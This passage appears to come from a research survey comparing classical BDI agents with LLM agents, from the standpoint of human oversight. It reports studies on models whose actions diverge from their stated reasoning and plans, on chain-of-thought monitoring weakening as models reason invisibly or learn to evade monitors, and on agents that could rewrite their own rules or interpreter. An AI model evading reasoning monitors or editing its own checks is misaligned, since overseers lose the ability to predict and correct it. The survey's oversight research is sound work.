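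Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found something similar when gpt-oss-20b moved through a simple maze with a key and a locked door. When they transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's choice followed the transplanted text. They also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the reasoning contained an explicit commitment to a move, the model's preferred move had settled before that commitment, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. So an overseer who waits for a sentence such as "I'll go left" learns about the choice late. The sentence isn't necessarily misleading, though, because the move the model chose when stopped at the end of its reasoning always matched its actual move.

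In three failures that Okcu and colleagues chose as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a move was blocked and then made it anyway. A BDI agent with that belief couldn't use a plan whose precondition was a clear path. But three selected cases don't show how often this happens. The model also gave its reports in answer to separate questions, so it may not have used the same information when it chose its move.

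To measure the problem more generally, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from the moves it usually made. If *V*(*a*) is the value of the position that move *a* leads to, the belief-action gap is

max<sub>*a*′</sub> E[*V*(*a*′)] − E[*V*(*a*)],

which is the expected value of the best move, given those beliefs, minus that of the move the model made. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The actions therefore fitted the estimated beliefs better after reasoning, but still imperfectly.

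These estimates are rough, so some of the gap may be measurement error. After the agent had reasoned, the method identified its exact location in only 13.1% of cases not used for training. The estimated preferences predicted 45.2% of moves, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Nobody has to estimate a BDI agent's beliefs, because they are in its belief store.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) found a weaker connection. Models produced a structured record and then an answer that was supposed to follow from it. Their answers often matched their records, but when the researchers edited a record, the models often failed to update the answer. Stronger instructions to follow the record helped only a little. Having ordinary code work out the answer from the record helped much more, which is essentially how a BDI interpreter uses an intention.

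Training also affects how closely a model follows its written reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested this on 400 choices between two actions in simulated household tasks. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for one action, the original model followed it 81.75% of the time and the trained model 28.25%. Being harder to mislead makes the trained model a better agent, but an overseer might also find it harder to redirect by correcting its reasoning. Even without writing any reasoning, the trained model chose correctly 80.75% of the time, compared with 86.50% when it reasoned first.

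### Will written reasoning remain useful to overseers?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring a model's written reasoning as a promising but fragile way to detect its intent to misbehave. The paper recommends using this monitoring alongside other safety methods, because some misbehavior would go unnoticed, and warns that developers' choices could make it less useful.

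In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote while reasoning. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning text would have trouble hiding anything in it. By September, safety researchers were concerned that OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

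OpenAI was less optimistic by November. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better, and some with changed architectures, reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will become harder as models become more intelligent.

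Developers may be able to counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning for how much information it gives about the model's output. This improved monitoring for all three models they tried it on. Each model's reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor.

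If this works on the largest models, developers will still have to retest the connection between reasoning and action for each new model. In a BDI agent, the interpreter's code connects intention to action, so adding a more capable planner doesn't weaken that connection.

### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

Plans are easier to check than reasoning because an overseer can compare the listed steps with the agent's actions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans for tasks in four benchmarks. They put each plan in the agent's context and let the agent work as usual. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step in order, with extra actions allowed in between. The table shows the range across the three models.

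| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALFWorld** (simulated housework) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| **Mind2Web** (tasks on websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** (fixing software bugs) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| **WebArena** (tasks on copies of websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

An agent has more chances to miss a step in a longer plan. If it had an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step, it would complete 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of five-step plans and 0.8⁹ ≈ 13% of nine-step plans. The Mind2Web results roughly fit this pattern. The ALFWorld results fall much faster, perhaps because the plan influences the agent less as the context grows or because the agent runs out of allowed actions.

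The exact percentages are uncertain because agreement between judges was low. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the program agreed with two human judges (0.31 and 0.34) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.35).

Oota and colleagues also wrote code that controlled the order of the steps, so the model couldn't skip ahead. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 56% when the code held the model to one fixed plan, and to 84% when it divided the task into subgoals for separate workers. It reached 92% when the code ran several candidate plans and kept the most promising result, but that version had more attempts. Enforcing a plan makes the agent more predictable, as Arjmandi's plan store also did, but how much it improves performance depends on the kind of plan.

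Even with enforcement, an overseer may not know how much of a plan the agent will complete. The models completed every step of a fixed plan within the allowed number of actions in only 54% to 73% of the ALFWorld tasks.

Agents also depart from plans that people give them. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan was to explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They scored how closely a run followed the plan with the formula

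compliance = (coverage × order × focus)<sup>1/3</sup>.

Coverage is the share of planned phases the agent carried out, order is the share it carried out in the right sequence, and focus falls if it adds phases that aren't in the plan. An agent that only explores the code, patches it and submits scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.63.

The models often followed habits from training instead of the plan. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs. When they moved reproduction after patching, Devstral-small kept doing it first. A BDI agent's developers can remove a behavior by deleting every plan that contains it, but deleting a step from an LLM agent's prompt may only make that step less likely. Repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more bugs.

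Some of these departures were probably sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs, whose descriptions probably contained all the information it needed. But someone who approved the original plan would want to know that the agent had changed it, because the model can treat skipping a backup as no more harmful than skipping a test.

### What hybrid agents let the model do

A hybrid agent combines a language model with a classical agent program. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, classify such systems by whether they use machine learning for beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They note that text describing an LLM agent's surroundings can easily correspond to a belief store. But calling the text a belief store doesn't ensure that the agent will act on it. Classifying hybrids by what the model is allowed to do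 is more useful to an overseer.

| The model may | The overseer can no longer assume that |
|---|---|
| **Translate language** | the agent's goals match what the user asked for, or its messages match its stores |
| **Propose beliefs** | every belief comes from a sensor or rule that someone has tested |
| **Choose among written plans** | a readable rule determines which plan the agent will use |
| **Write new plans** | a person has reviewed everything the agent might do |
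| **Change the agent's goals, rules or code** | checks made before the change still apply |

ChatBDI gives its language model one of the more limited roles. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes the model as an interface between people and BDI agents. If Dana's assistant worked this way, the model could fail to detect that she was withdrawing her request, or report that the booking was cancelled while the plan was still in the store. She could catch either mistake by checking the store, which would still show what the assistant was going to do.

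*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a case where giving the language model a slightly larger role would remove this protection. Lilobot is a program that plays a child so that helpline volunteers can practise. It matches a trainee's message to an entry on a list, updates its beliefs, such as whether the child can trust the trainee, and chooses a scripted reply. A language model could do the matching or write the replies. It could also take over when a message doesn't match any entry, bypassing the BDI reasoning. Lilobot's stored beliefs and goals would then no longer explain its reply, so a log would have to record when the model bypassed that reasoning.

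If a model proposes beliefs, the BDI agent may act on a misreading. For example, the model could misread the client's email and tell Dana's assistant that the meeting starts at 3 pm. The proofs by Dennis and colleagues would still cover what the assistant decides given that belief, but the assistant would book the room for the wrong time. Keeping beliefs in a separate store at least makes such mistakes easier to correct. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that language models have no proper "Tell" operation for permanently changing a fact. If a user tells a model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this in the current conversation, but its weights don't change. With a belief store, Dana can correct the time once, and every plan that reads it will use the new time. A memory file gives an LLM agent some of the same benefit,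 if the model uses the file.

Bădică and colleagues also describe NatBDI, in which a language model chooses among plans that developers have written. The developers can test each plan in advance, but they can't be sure which one the model will choose.

The change is bigger when the model writes the plans, but an overseer can still read them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* recommends letting the model propose beliefs and draft plans while the surrounding program uses explicit rules to decide whether to adopt, keep or revise them. In its example of an agent that looks after electric vehicles, a battery overheats. The model might propose the belief that recent fast charging is the cause, and a plan to collect more temperature data, run a simulation and reduce the vehicle's power if the risk is high. The program checks each step and allows only a reversible reduction in power. If a check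 fails, it takes no action and alerts a person.

Once the program adopts such a plan and executes it step by step, the stored plan predicts the agent's actions just as a hand-written one would. But people can't review the plan before the agent starts, as they could with a plan library. The program therefore needs to check each new plan, as Soteria does, and its designers need to decide which plans a person must approve.

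### Agents that change themselves

An agent that can change its own goals or rules creates a further problem. The BDI language 3APL originally had rules that could modify an agent's intentions while it was running, but later versions dropped them. More recently, *astra-langchain4j* reports that researchers proposed extending the BDI platform JadexV so that a language model could revise rules, but hadn't yet implemented it.

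Suppose Dana's assistant can edit its own exit conditions, and it deletes "she withdraws the request" because that condition once made it cancel a booking by mistake. The edit might look like a reasonable bug fix. Dana could still read the new conditions and predict that the assistant would now ignore a withdrawal. But her review of the old conditions would no longer apply, and she would have to reread the conditions after every edit.

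If the assistant could also rewrite its interpreter, even reading the stores wouldn't be enough, because the new interpreter might ignore the intention store or take actions that weren't in it. Proofs and tests of the old code wouldn't be enough either. The Remote Agent's deadlock came from code that programmers wrote after the verification study had ended, and a self-modifying agent could add unverified code many times a day.

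If an LLM agent can write to the file of lasting rules that the scaffold adds to every request, it can change its own instructions and so its later behavior, even if nobody designed it to. The simplest protection is to keep the scaffold's code, the permission rules and the stop control where the agent can't write to them. The agent can still propose changes, which its developers can test as they would any new version of the program.

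### Are developers neglecting older methods?

Several agent researchers think developers of LLM agents are ignoring useful work. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for intelligent agents, which researchers had defined by the mid-1990s as programs that act autonomously in an environment to meet their design objectives. The field also had standard languages for agents to communicate and methods for them to negotiate and coordinate. Botti wants developers to use this work instead of reinventing it. Agiollo and Omicini warn against "eliminativism", the tendency to treat concepts such as beliefs and intentions as unnecessary once a model performs well, because it makes intelligent systems harder to design properly.

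Giving an old idea a new name isn't necessarily a problem, and these complaints alone don't show that older methods would improve LLM agents. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues more specifically that if an agent's plans serve an explicit goal, designers can reason about when it should give up. An agent booking a flight can stop once it has tried every route within a sensible area, so it won't book a trip from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. An LLM agent has no such explicit intention, and people can only infer one from its behavior. If the person it is supposed to meet isn't available, it might make an appointment with somebody else.

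Dignum and Dignum think a wrong action can be worse than no action. Other agents may respond to the mistake before anyone notices, and someone then has to find and reverse all the consequences, whereas an agent that gets stuck can ask its user. They therefore suggest starting with a classical agent and using a language model for particular parts, such as the details of a complex action, while the classical agent checks the result.

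Their examples are hypothetical, but evidence supports the general concern. Oota and colleagues found that LLM agents often don't carry out their declared plans. *Stop Means Stop* found that some agent software also lets sensitive actions run after a user has cancelled them. Harland and colleagues' method for BDI agents avoids this.

Wooldridge (2026) gave a keynote on the subject at AAMAS, the field's main conference. In the abstract, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, he asks what three decades of research can teach the developers of LLM agents. He writes that language models have given "new life to our old dream" of teams of expert programs, and that DeepMind's co-Scientist has exactly the structure that researchers envisaged decades ago.

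The best reply to the critics is that classical agents could do only what somebody had prepared them to do. Bădică and colleagues describe the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" in older expert systems, whose developers had to collect facts and rules from human experts largely by hand. BDI plan libraries have a similar problem. Nobody can list everything a trainee might type, and Lilobot gives a default reply to any message that isn't on its list.

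BDI researchers knew about this limitation. Georgeff and colleagues' panel discussed the criticism that the design was poorly suited to agents that must learn and adapt. Pollack answered that Bratman's theory doesn't prevent an agent from learning, but also doesn't have to explain how it would. Georgeff defended stored plans because an agent with limited time shouldn't have to create every plan from scratch. Stored plans made sense for the applications of the time, such as diagnosing faults on the space shuttle and controlling factory processes, where similar situations recurred. They are less helpful when every task is different.

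For example, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 191 of 497 real software bugs in Liu and colleagues' tests using the standard four-phase plan, which contained no information about any particular bug. A BDI programmer would have had to write plans for finding and repairing such bugs in advance. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because its training data may have included some of the solutions, and all four models fixed almost none of the bugs in a harder benchmark. But later models are much stronger, and a BDI agent's plan library still grows only as fast as people can write plans.

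Asking the user whenever the agent gets stuck also has a drawback. An agent with a small plan library would get stuck often, and people may pay less attention as the requests add up, as they seemed to in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. Dignum and Dignum acknowledge that classical agents are limited because people have to supply all the agents' knowledge, and that their own research community has failed to communicate its results.

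LLM agents' success on varied tasks is a strong argument against returning to hand-written plan libraries, but it doesn't help an overseer predict what an agent will do next. Explicit intentions do help with prediction, but they don't supply the plans a library lacks. A hybrid in which the model writes a plan and ordinary code carries it out could offer some of both benefits. People would no longer have to write every plan, but they would need a reliable way to check the model's plans.

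The designer of such a hybrid still has to decide how firmly to hold the model to its plan. In Oota and colleagues' housework tasks, the three models succeeded 52% to 56% of the time when code held them to a fixed plan, and 55% to 66% when they could revise the remaining steps after each action. On software bug tasks, two of the three did worse when they could revise. Revision also makes the agent harder to predict, because the overseer can rely only on the current step. The model may replace all the later steps before the agent reaches them.
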